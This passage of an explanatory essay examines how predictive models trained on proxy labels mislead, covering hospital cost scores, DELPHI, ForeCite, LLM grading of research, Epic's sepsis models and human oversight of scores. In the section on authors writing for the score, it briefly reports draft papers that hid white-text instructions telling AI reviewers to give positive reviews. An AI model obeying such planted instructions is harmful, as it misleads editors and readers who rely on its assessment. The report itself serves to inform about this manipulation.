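where G is the amount by which the predictor reduces the average squared error on the proxy. C is the average covariance between the new predictions and the goal among people who are alike on all the other features. In the example, G is 1 million, since the squared error on spending falls from 1,000² to zero. C is −1 million, because the prediction is $1,000 too high for the healthier patient and $1,000 too low for the sicker one, compared with the average need of $5,000. The formula gives 3 million, and the squared error on need does rise from 1 million to 4 million.

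The predictor therefore improves predictions of the goal only if C is more than half of G. If the proxy differs from the goal only by random noise unrelated to the features, C equals G, and the usual advice to add more data is right. If C is zero or negative, a predictor that improves predictions of the proxy always worsens predictions of the goal. The same reasoning could count against including neighbourhood in a model that uses arrests as a proxy for crime.

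Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial copy of the hospital data, which the 2019 researchers had released in place of the real data to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict costs. The larger one used 150 predictors, including age, sex, race and past spending. The smaller one used 128 predictors, all about current health. They counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic conditions the following year. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of these patients and also more Black patients.

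The smaller model was still trained on the wrong label, but it could learn only how illness relates to spending, while the larger one could also learn which patients spend a lot for other reasons. Since the researchers removed 22 predictors at once, the result doesn't show which of them made the larger model worse at predicting need. Removing predictors wouldn't always help. One that bears directly on illness could improve predictions of both cost and need, so dropping it could make both less accurate.

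A developer can use ordinary training data to measure how a predictor relates to the proxy. Working out how it relates to the goal requires either assumptions or data on the goal itself. Without data on the goal, prediction therefore needs a theory of where the training data came from, as causal research does.

### Why more of the same data cannot help

Two incompatible explanations imply exactly the same observations, a problem Mukundan and colleagues call *non-identifiability*. More records of the same kind would not solve it, just as they would not have helped the employer tell careless leavers from diligent ones.

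They also apply the idea to counting infections. Suppose a city records 1,000 cases of a disease. There may have been 2,000 infections, of which doctors detected half, or 10,000, of which they detected a tenth. Counting the cases more carefully would not show which figure is right, though the two could call for very different responses. Health spending has the same ambiguity, since a low bill can mean good health or poor access to care. Collecting ten times as many bills would make the average more precise but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

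A developer can make the computer select one explanation, for instance by adding a penalty that favours simple models. But Mukundan and colleagues point out that the observations did not identify that explanation as the true one.

### What kind of evidence can help

The most direct remedy is to measure the goal separately for some of the people scored. The researchers in the hospital study did this when they compared the scores with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure. The manufacturer was able to repeat their count of chronic conditions on its own national data, so it already had the necessary information. Until then, the scores had been compared only with costs.

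A sample too small to train a new model can still show how closely the score tracks the goal. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot measure the goal for everyone should measure it for a small group and use the results to decide which predictors to keep. Suppose a hospital had doctors thoroughly examine 400 randomly chosen patients and found a correlation of 0.5 between score and need. The usual margin of error would put the true correlation between about 0.42 and 0.57. By contrast, two correlations of 0.7 allow anything from −0.02 to 1.00, and collecting more bills would not narrow that range. A sample of 400 might still include too few people from a small minority to reveal a gap like the one in the 2019 study, so the hospital might have to examine extra patients from that group.

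The new measure must also not share the old one's faults. For example, adding the number of specialist visits to a cost model would be little use as a check, because a patient who can't get to a specialist has both fewer visits and lower bills. A blood test is better because its result doesn't depend on how much anyone has spent. But test results cover only the patients who had the test, unless the hospital tests a random sample.

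In lecture slides, Obermeyer (2023) objects to labels that record doctors' opinions, which are common in systems that read medical images, because a model trained on them learns the doctors' errors along with their judgement. Obermeyer prefers to train on the results of physical tests, such as whether a coronary artery is blocked, which he calls a good but imperfect proxy. In the retinopathy trials, the human graders had better images than the system did, which suggests that the objection has limits.

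Researchers can also look for cases where the proxy changes but the goal does not. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Random assignment made the two groups equally ill on average, yet the patients of Black doctors accepted more preventive care. This is direct evidence that use of care depends on more than need. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used differences between hospital shifts in a similar way in their heart attack study.

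Sometimes nobody can get such evidence, and the data leave a range of possible answers. Mukundan and colleagues would ask whether the planned action is justified throughout that range. A hospital with two correlations of 0.9 knows that its score correlates at least 0.62 with need across its patients as a whole. That may be enough to decide which patients a nurse should call first, provided the hospital also checks for groups whose needs the score understates. With two correlations of 0.7, the range includes zero, so the hospital can't rule out that choosing patients at random would find the sickest just as well.

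## Can a model score importance or quality?

A journal has no direct way to check a paper's importance score, whereas a hospital can check a risk score by examining some of its patients. The journal can only ask experts or wait to see what other researchers do with the paper. Likewise, some systems that score research predict how much attention a paper will get, and others try to produce the grade an expert would have given it.

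### DELPHI's network of papers

DELPHI, which James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 2021, predicts how much attention a paper will get. It uses a *graph*, a network of linked points called nodes. The nodes stand for papers, authors, institutions and other things, according to MIT News' *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research*. Weis and Jacobson built the graph from 42 biotechnology journals, covering 1980 to 2019, and it had over 7.8 million nodes and 201 million links. They used it to calculate features that describe how a new paper is spreading. There are 29 of these features, mostly about citations and the authors' networks, according to Horizons' *Algorithms predict the success of publications*.

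A paper is labelled high-impact if its *centrality* in the same graph is in the top 5% five years after publication. Centrality measures how well connected a node is, and DELPHI's version adjusts for age so that papers don't gain just from being older. Unlike a citation count, centrality can favour a paper with 50 citations from several fields over one with 50 citations from a single narrow specialty.

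MIT News reports that DELPHI found over twice as many high-impact papers as citation counts alone, including 60% of the "hidden gems" that a citation threshold would miss. But "high-impact" means high centrality, which Weis and Jacobson trained DELPHI to predict, so the comparison judged DELPHI on its own training target. De-Arteaga and colleagues made the same complaint about comparisons between people and machines.

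A better test used experts' opinions. In a blinded test on 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014, Weis and Jacobson found that DELPHI identified 19, in some cases within a year of publication. A random 5% of papers would have included one of the 20 on average.

The press reported this result inconsistently. MIT News reported that DELPHI had found all the papers on the list. Horizons reported that DELPHI had correctly predicted in 19 cases out of 20 whether a publication would reach the top 5%. The Horizons version would be a much weaker result, because a program that always answered "no" would also be right for 95% of papers.

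DELPHI found 19 of the 20 technologies, which is some evidence that centrality tracks importance, because the experts' list didn't come from the graph. But the experts chose with hindsight. They could name only technologies they had heard of, and they had heard of them partly because the papers had spread. A sound idea that nobody took up would be missing from both the experts' list and DELPHI's top 5%, so it would not count as a miss. The test also doesn't measure false alarms. If DELPHI had flagged 5,000 papers to catch those 19, the result would be the same whether the other 4,981 were excellent or worthless. With only 20 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 75%.

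Weis and Jacobson also named 50 papers from 2018 that they expected to reach the top 5%. This forecast can't benefit from hindsight, but checking it would show only how well DELPHI predicts centrality.

### Using DELPHI to give out money

Weis and Jacobson proposed DELPHI as a tool that governments, charities and investors could use to build a varied portfolio of research, including good work that might otherwise languish. For this to succeed, extra money must also do the most good in the research that DELPHI flags. DELPHI's score depends on early signs that people are using a paper, so some of the research it flags may be about to succeed anyway, and research that nobody has noticed gives no signal. A funder could test this by awarding some grants with DELPHI's help and others without it, then asking specialists what each group of grants had produced.

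Horizons collected objections from scientists. Daniel Koch of King's College London pointed out that citations still mostly define "impactful", so the system optimises science's references to itself. Andreas Bender, who directs an innovation campus in Berlin, expected it to carry existing academic biases into the future. Julia Gala de Pablo of the University of Tokyo would not want software like this to analyse "my clearly Hispanic-sounding female name" for funding decisions.

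Weis shares some of this worry. In the MIT News article, Weis hopes to find deserving researchers regardless of their institution or connections, but warns that a model might learn to rely on authors' past citations or affiliations. This is hard to avoid when most of the features describe citations and author networks.

### Predicting citations from the text

DELPHI can score a paper only after it starts spreading, but the journal editor needs a score on the day a manuscript arrives. Hull and Bihlo (2025), in *ForeCite*, came close to building the editor's system. They adapted language models to predict a paper's average monthly citations from its text, and trained their best model on 16% of a collection of more than 900,000 biomedical papers from 2000 to 2024. On test papers, its ranking correlated at 0.826 with the ranking by actual citations, compared with 0.556 for the best earlier system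 they cite.

The test papers came from the same years as the training papers, though, and an editor needs predictions about the future. Hull and Bihlo therefore trained a smaller model on papers from before 2023 and tested it on later ones. The correlation was 0.713 at first and had fallen to 0.511 by mid-2025. Part of that decline may be noise, because a paper a few months old has had little time to collect citations. Research fashions also change, and old training papers can't reflect a topic's recent rise in popularity.

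Hull and Bihlo call citation rates a weak proxy for real scholarly impact. Their example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability, which laid the foundations of computer science but, they say, was hardly cited for decades. A journal that sorted manuscripts by predicted citations would surely have rejected it, and the prediction would have looked correct for decades, as with the invented dosing paper.

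### Asking a language model for a grade

The other approach is to predict what an expert would think of a paper, which requires many expert opinions. The UK collects them through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), its national assessment of university research. *Can small and reasoning large language models score journal articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2026) describes the 2021 exercise. Its 1,120 experts, mostly senior professors, read the articles that universities submitted and gave each one a grade from 1* (nationally recognised) to 4* (world leading), based on its originality, significance and rigour. The grades influence seven years of research grants.

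In *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, Thelwall and Yaghi (2025) tested whether ChatGPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, could reproduce the results of the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF). They sampled up to 200 articles from each of the REF's 34 subject areas. They gave the model the REF's definition of quality along with each article's title and abstract, then averaged its grades over 30 attempts. The correlation with the REF results was 0.08 in philosophy and 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, with most other areas in between. Only clinical medicine had a negative correlation, −0.12.

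Asking repeatedly helps because a language model's answers vary at random. Let r be the correlation between a single round of answers and the experts' grades, and let ρ be the correlation between one round of answers and another. The average of n rounds then has a correlation with the grades of

r / √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With r at 0.3 and ρ at 0.25, averaging five rounds raises the correlation to 0.47 and averaging thirty raises it to 0.57, but no number of rounds can raise it above 0.60. Averaging removes the random part of the answers and leaves any misjudgement they share. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) suggests that averaging 30 scores might roughly double the correlation, as it does in this example.

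The clinical medicine result is puzzling. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* found that ChatGPT gave higher scores to medical articles with more citations. Experts' grades in medicine also rise with citations, so one would expect ChatGPT's scores and the grades to rise together. The 2025 study may have happened to draw its articles from a few unusual departments, or the result may reflect some peculiarity of UK medicine.

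Newer models have done better. Thelwall (2026), in *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality*, scored 107,212 UK articles five times each. Scores from ChatGPT-4o, a larger model, correlated positively with the REF results in 33 of the 34 areas. They matched the results better than long-term citation rates did in 21 areas, though citations were clearly more useful in physics. ChatGPT-5 mini did better still, and its departmental averages matched the results better than citations did in 31 areas, with correlations as high as 0.905.

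### A department's average is also a proxy

These correlations compare the model's score for an article with its department's average REF grade, not with an expert's grade for that article. The individual grades no longer exist, and the public results give only the share of each department's work at each grade. If 90% of a department's articles received 4* and 10% received 3*, all of them count as 3.9*, including those that received 3*.

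Judging a model by how well its scores correlate with department averages can make it look worse than it is. If only 10% of the variation in article quality lies between departments rather than within them, an article's quality has a correlation of √0.10, or about 0.32, with its department's average. If the model's scores had a correlation of 0.6 with quality and no other connection to the department, their correlation with the average would be only 0.6 × 0.32, or about 0.19.

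It can also make a model look better than it is. Thelwall and Mohammadi warn that a model may favour some departments for their writing style or usual methods. In the same imaginary field, a model that only recognised departments could match the averages perfectly, but its scores would have a correlation of 0.32 with the quality of individual articles.

The highest published correlations therefore need explaining. If a model's scores are related to departmental averages only through the quality of the articles, they can't correlate with those averages more strongly than quality itself does. Taken at face value, the correlation of 0.78 in psychology would require at least 61% of the variation in quality to lie between departments, since 0.78² is about 0.61. That could happen in a sample made up mostly of very strong and very weak departments. Otherwise, the scores probably reflected something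 else about the departments. Thelwall and Yaghi note that the REF results are public, so they might have been in the model's training data.

*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using private ratings of 58 individual articles, which reviewers at the University of Sheffield's Information School had made for their own department. Scores from three models had moderate positive correlations with these ratings. The scores can therefore distinguish better articles from worse ones to some extent, even within one department, though the sample was small and came from a single field.

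The correlations were moderate whether the models received the full text or only the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models' ability is "a guess rather than an evaluation". Rigour is one of the three qualities that REF experts grade, but an abstract contains little evidence of it. At best, a model can learn that articles with a certain kind of abstract tend to be rigorous. The written reports fit this explanation. The human reviewers made specific points that drew on knowledge of the field, while ChatGPT's comments were general and repetitive.

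A single score also means little by itself, because the models give most articles similar scores. Langfeldt and colleagues consider a prediction of 3.05 almost useless until someone works out where it ranks in a larger set.

### High grades for retracted papers

Guessing an article's quality from its abstract should go wrong when the abstract is impressive but the research is unsound. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, looked at 217 articles that had attracted a lot of online attention. Journals had retracted (formally withdrawn) most of them, and the others had corrections or doubts attached. In September 2024 they gave ChatGPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts and asked it to grade each article 30 times. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. ChatGPT gave 190 of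 the articles fairly high grades, and 73% of the 217 averaged between 3* and 4*.

The age of the model's training data explains very little of this, since only eight of the articles drew their first serious criticism after the data ended. The model could also use information about a retraction when the input included it. The researchers accidentally submitted two further articles with a retraction notice in place of the abstract, and these scored 1.01 and 1.13.

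The researchers then turned findings from retracted articles into 61 plain statements and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive. One statement named the earliest known species of cheetah, which scientists had described from a single fossil that turned out to be forged. The journal retracted that article in 2012.

A high grade for a retracted article isn't always a mistake, because journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication, and the findings may still be sound. Thelwall and colleagues also didn't grade a matched group of sound articles, so they can't rule out that the retracted ones scored a little lower than similar sound articles would have. A professor who saw only an abstract couldn't detect fabricated data either, but professors on a REF panel have the whole article, and a specialist may well remember a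 famous retraction.

OpenAI has since released much stronger models than ChatGPT-4o mini. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three newer models that anyone can download more directly whether articles had been retracted. Given the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, GPT OSS 120B failed to identify 82% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. The models very rarely labelled sound articles as retracted.

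Thelwall also asked the models whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 flagged such errors in at least 97% of each journal's articles, so its results were useless for telling bad work from good. The manual check of 30 articles found that some of the flagged errors did not exist and others were trivial.

The models in these tests did not search the web. A model that can search may find a retraction notice, but only after someone has discovered the problem and the journal has retracted the paper. The tests also leave out the strongest current models, which may be much better at finding real errors in a paper's full text.

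### When authors write for the score

Researchers wrote all these articles for human readers, and might write differently if they expected a model to grade them. Anders Sandberg of the University of Oxford responded to DELPHI by quoting Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

At first, good researchers also tend to write good abstracts, so a model that uses only abstracts can rank papers fairly well. Then a funder or university begins to reward high scores. Authors look for the easiest way to raise theirs, and rewriting an abstract takes an afternoon while better research may take years. Some authors oversell their work and others refuse to, so the scores begin to differ for reasons unrelated to quality.

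A simple model shows how much damage this can do. Let the score be the sum of quality and salesmanship, with the two unrelated and the variance of quality set to 1. If v is the variance of salesmanship, the correlation between score and quality is

1 / √(1 + v)

When v is 0.25, the correlation is 0.89. If the rewards raise v to 3, the correlation falls to 0.50, even though the papers are no worse and the scoring model is the same. A developer who retested the model on papers from before the rewards would still find 0.89. If every author oversold by the same amount, v and the ranking would stay the same, so the harm comes from differences between authors. In time the research may also suffer, since people who spend their time on experiments will lose grants to those who spend it polishing abstracts.

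Thelwall (2025), in *Research quality evaluation by AI in the era of large language models*, expects authors to oversell their work to impress the AI. If AI scores replaced citation-based journal rankings, journals would have a reason to allow this. Hull and Bihlo likewise warn of "citation hacking", in which authors adjust their style to raise their predicted citations. These are predictions, and evidence is lacking that authors have already manipulated AI quality scores in this way.

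People have tried to inflate citation counts and to influence AI reviewers. Wilhite and Fong surveyed researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business for *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (2012), and about a fifth said that an editor had pressed them to add superfluous citations to the editor's own journal. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 draft papers online that contained hidden instructions, some in white text, telling AI tools to give a positive review. Seventeen papers are very few, and their authors wanted to pass peer review rather than raise a quality score. Still, they added the instructions when they only suspected that an AI tool might read their papers.

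### Essays that please a computer

Schools and testing companies have more experience with automatic grading than research funders do. Ellis Page, who developed an early essay-scoring program in the 1960s, was open about using proxies. He used the word "trins" (for intrinsic) for the qualities teachers care about, such as fluency, and "proxes" (for approximations) for the things a computer could count, such as commas and word length.

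In 2012 Shermis and Hamner compared nine essay-scoring programs on 22,029 school essays from six US states and found that the programs could produce scores similar to those of human graders. The pupils had written those essays for people, though, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they wrote for the software.

Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, worked with a group of students to build a generator whose essays would score well with grading software. It turns up to three keywords into grammatical nonsense full of long words. A commercial grading program gave one of its essays, on privacy, 5.4 points out of 6. A current language model would probably recognise the nonsense, and no sensible pupil would hand it in. But pupils can learn from their grades that long words raise their scores, and their teacher may then take the higher grades as proof that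 they reason better.

### Weak alternatives and large groups

People who defend these scores can fairly point out that a funder's other options are also flawed. Citations can't help a funder judge a paper published last month. Thelwall adds that they directly reflect only one of the three dimensions of quality and have little value in some of the social sciences, arts and humanities. Human assessors also take shortcuts. A professor with hundreds of articles to grade may guess from the abstract, and Wonkhe's *Before we automate REF there are three issues* describes REF panels as already relying heavily on signals and proxies, particularly when time is short.

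The published correlations are measured against the panels' own grades, so they can't show whether a model guesses better than a hurried professor. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need a better judgement than either gives, such as a slow reading by several specialists.

A model's average score for a department can be useful even when its score for a single article is not, partly because averaging can reduce error. If the model's grade for one article is typically wrong by 0.6, and the errors are independent, its average for 100 articles is typically wrong by only 0.06, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of articles.

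Averaging doesn't reduce errors that affect a whole group. Thelwall and Yaghi found that ChatGPT tended to be more positive about most health and physical sciences than about other fields. If it scores every history article 0.3 too low, a history department's average will be 0.3 too low however many articles it submits. Averages might therefore help a funder compare chemistry departments, until the departments learn to write for the model. They are a poor basis for dividing money between chemistry and history, and a worse one for deciding whether to promote a particular chemist.

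### The rules for the next UK assessment

UK universities will submit work for the next REF by November 2028. The results will inform how the funding bodies share out about £2 billion a year, according to the exercise's official site (REF 2029, 2026). The final rules came out on 11 November 2026. Salmon (2026) reports in *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?* that panel members may not upload submissions to an AI tool or use AI to generate judgements of quality. They may use AI only for internal administration, as Roberts (2026) explains in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*. Citations keep a limited role. The panels for the health, life and physical sciences and one social science sub-panel will use them, but the arts and humanities panel won't.

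Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) reports that Catriona Firth of Research England, one of the bodies that run the REF, called the exercise "not the place to experiment" with AI because so much money is at stake. Firth did not rule out changes after 2029, but wants thorough tests first. According to Salmon, Firth also thinks that policymakers and researchers would have to regard a new method as robust, and that this may limit the use of AI even as models rapidly get better at evaluating research.

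Richard Watermeyer and James Wilsdon, who specialize in research policy, suggested at the same conference that the ban will become increasingly hard to sustain. The usual compromise is to let AI propose grades and have people confirm them. Wonkhe warns that panel members might then do less of the deep reading they need to check those grades competently.

The ban applies to panel members, but universities decide which articles the panels see. Watermeyer's research found that some institutions were already creating generative AI tools for the REF in 2025. LSE's *Use of AI in REF preparations* allows staff to use AI for early tasks, such as identifying eligible articles and drafting descriptions of their impact, as long as people check and edit the results. If a university went further and chose its articles by AI grade, a paper like the dosing study might never reach the experts who could recognise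 its importance.

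## Do people trust the scores more than they should?

Having people confirm the grades a model proposes works only if they can tell when a grade is wrong. Hospitals, courts and benefits offices rely on the same safeguard when they promise that a person makes the final decision. Researchers have found that some people follow scores too closely and others ignore good ones. Some people also correct bad scores, usually because they have information about the case that the model lacks. A wrong label is harder to correct, because the score can look right in every case.

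### How false security builds up

False security, as Jacobs and Wallach use the term, can develop even when everyone does their job properly. Suppose a hospital buys a model that predicts health costs, and wants to use it to find patients who need extra care.

Suppose a hospital uses a model that predicts patients' costs, and the screen shows one patient's score as 83 out of 100 under the heading "risk". The score looks like a measurement because it is so exact, but the exactness comes only from arithmetic. (Averaging ChatGPT's grades likewise made them steadier, but did not make them account for retractions.) A nurse would naturally read "risk" as the risk of getting sicker. When the hospital asks whether the model works, the vendor reports a high AUC and good calibration, both measured against costs. When someone asks whether the model is fair, an auditor finds that Black and white patients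 with the same score go on to have the same costs and approves it, an audit that the algorithm in the 2019 hospital study could have passed.

The hospital now has three reassuring results, but together they provide little more evidence than one would, because each compares the score with the same cost data.

Finally the score reaches a doctor, whose job is to catch any mistakes. The doctor has a few minutes, and knows that the vendor tested the model, the hospital chose it and an auditor approved it. The vendor tells customers that the score is no substitute for a doctor's judgement. They all rely on a check they think someone else has made, and nobody has compared the scores with how ill the patients are.

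### Why an explanation does not expose a wrong label

Developers often try to make a model trustworthy by showing which facts raised or lowered a score. In a simple additive model, the score is

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a fact about the patient and each b is its weight. The explanation lists the largest terms. Suppose the score of 83 comes mostly from heart failure, two hospital stays and a prescription for insulin. A doctor sees three signs of serious illness and feels reassured. But training chose every weight to fit costs, so the list explains only why the model expects this patient to be expensive. Another patient, who can rarely get to a clinic, might score 30 because of few visits and few prescriptions. That explanation would look sensible too, since healthy people also have few visits and few prescriptions.

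*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) argues that people often mistake target specification bias for a lack of transparency, although it affects transparent and opaque models alike. Doctors usually want to know what would happen if every patient had the same treatment, or the same access to tests. Hospital records can't show this, because the patients in them didn't all get the same care. Better records may even make the problem worse, since the misleading patterns are real and a model will learn them more accurately.

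An explanation can sometimes reveal the fault. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia looked wrong to anyone who knew how dangerous that combination is. But doctors would have had no reason to question an equally unsuitable rule that matched their expectations.

### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Sepsis kills quickly, and early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want a warning before doctors suspect it. Epic's first sepsis model recalculated a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 20 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospital set the model to send an alert when the score was 6 or higher.

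The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes two weaknesses in the label. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

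In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the university tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, using a definition of sepsis closer to the government's. This was the study that found an AUC of 0.63, well below what Epic had claimed. Liu and colleagues report that the model sent alerts for 18% of all patients but still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis during their stay. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently.

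Even 0.63 may have been too high. Suppose a nurse notices at 2:00 that a patient is feverish and confused. At 2:15 a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 2:40 the model's score jumps from 3 to 9, partly because of those orders, and triggers an alert. At 3:10 new test results show that the patient meets the official criteria for sepsis. A researcher who checks whether the alert came before the sepsis will credit the model with a 30-minute warning, even though the doctor acted 25 minutes before the alert.

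This problem is called *label leakage*. Information about the outcome gets into the model's predictors, here through the doctors' response to the illness. Epic's first model was especially prone to it because its predictors included antibiotics.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on such information. They studied 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when sepsis is possible) before the patient met the official criteria. The researchers then evaluated the same model in three ways:

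| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The researchers looked at each kind of order separately, and accuracy fell most when they counted only predictions made before a blood culture, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) points out that a prediction is unlikely to make a difference once doctors have ordered the culture.

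Leakage doesn't account for the whole drop, because predictions made earlier in a stay also use less data. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, though Epic's fell further. An order is also an imperfect sign of suspicion, since a doctor may order a test without thinking of sepsis. The study covered only one hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of Epic's model and found an AUC of 0.65, but it didn't separate out what doctors already knew.

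The hospitals that adopted the model based on Epic's figures trusted it too much, but their staff may well have given its alerts too little weight. If only 5% of the patients flagged before treatment have sepsis, a nurse sees 19 false alarms for each real case and soon learns to dismiss the alerts. An unusually good alert would then get no more attention than the rest.

### The model that replaced it

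Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model. For predictions made before doctors' first relevant order, the new model's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. This is good evidence that the new model can flag sepsis before doctors act on it, not only afterward.

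Epic's new model still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To find one case that will begin within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Some hospitals have had encouraging results with other systems. Liu and colleagues cite one whose introduction was followed by fewer deaths, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organizations, with a total of 731 hospitals, used its new model. More than 100 organizations still used the old one.

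The label in the 2026 study also depends on what doctors do. A patient counted as having sepsis only if they had signs of organ damage, a culture, and at least two doses of antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. If the model flagged a patient whose sepsis the doctors had missed, the researchers would have counted that correct alert as a false alarm.

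The official time of onset can also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition that many sepsis models use as their label. A model can therefore alert clinicians before the patient meets that definition and still be too late to help.

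The researchers also ran a fairness audit and found no group for which the model did notably better or worse than expected from the group's sepsis rate. But the audit used the same label. At MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, 2.3% of white patients' visits and 1.3% of Black patients' visits met the criteria. The difference may be real, for instance if the white patients were older. Suppose instead that 23 in every 1,000 patients in both groups had sepsis, and doctors treated all 23 in one group but only 13 in the other. The recorded rates would still be 2.3% and 1.3%, and a model that predicted the label perfectly would pass the audit while missing ten cases in every 1,000 patients in one group. Nothing published suggests that this happened in Cleveland, but an audit against this label could not have detected it.

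### What people do when they know more than the model

A person who knows something the model doesn't should depart from its prediction in just the cases where that knowledge matters. People find this difficult. In the first experiment of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in front of them. They tended towards a fixed compromise:

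final answer = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction

with about the same weight w every time, whether or not they had useful extra information. Say the algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas and 100 lamps. A shopkeeper who has heard that a storm is coming expects to sell 180 umbrellas, and has a vague feeling that lamps will sell only 60. With w at one half, the shopkeeper's answers are 140 and 80. If the real figures turn out to be 180 and 100, the shopkeeper has trusted the algorithm too much about umbrellas and too little about lamps. In the experiment, this habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

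In a second experiment, telling participants which facts the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even though they could not see how it worked. They could then tell whether the prediction already included their own information. A third experiment cut error by 34% by steering people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for information it lacked.

Being able to inspect the model seems to help less. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes an experiment in which 280 people predicted demand for bikes, some with a model whose workings they could inspect and some with an opaque one. It reports no significant difference in error between the two groups. Letting people adjust the predictions made them more likely to choose the model, which improved their results. That is useful when the model is good and its label is what people want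 to know, as in this experiment. With a poor label, being able to adjust the predictions might only make people more comfortable with a score they should doubt.

Experts sometimes give a model too little weight. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information and ignored the overlap between the two. Ignoring the overlap could be a serious mistake with a sepsis model. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance of sepsis and orders a blood culture, and the order raises the patient's score enough to trigger an alert. If the doctor treats the alert as a second opinion and raises the estimate to 60%, the same suspicion has been counted twice.

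None of these experiments tested whether people make different decisions once they learn that a "risk" score really predicts costs or arrests. Nearly all the earlier ones assumed that the model predicted the outcome of interest, so they could not have tested this. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023 and found no experiment that separated justified doubts about a model with the wrong target from dislike of algorithms. An employer or agency that sees staff ignoring a score may therefore press them to follow it when their doubts are sound. The closest evidence, the result on disclosing a model's inputs, is encouraging, but participants in that experiment agreed on what they were predicting.

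### Child welfare screeners who overrode faulty scores

Some of the best evidence that people can correct a score comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives call workers a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports to investigate. After its launch in August 2016, a technical fault fed some wrong inputs into the model, often zeros in place of real counts. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off.

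In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. The data covered 11,802 reports, including some from before the launch. The workers did use the tool. Among cases whose correct score required an investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. But the workers' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the scores on their screens.

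Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The investigations largely supported their decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Workers were not as good at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. When the screen wrongly called for an investigation, they still went ahead 57% of the time.

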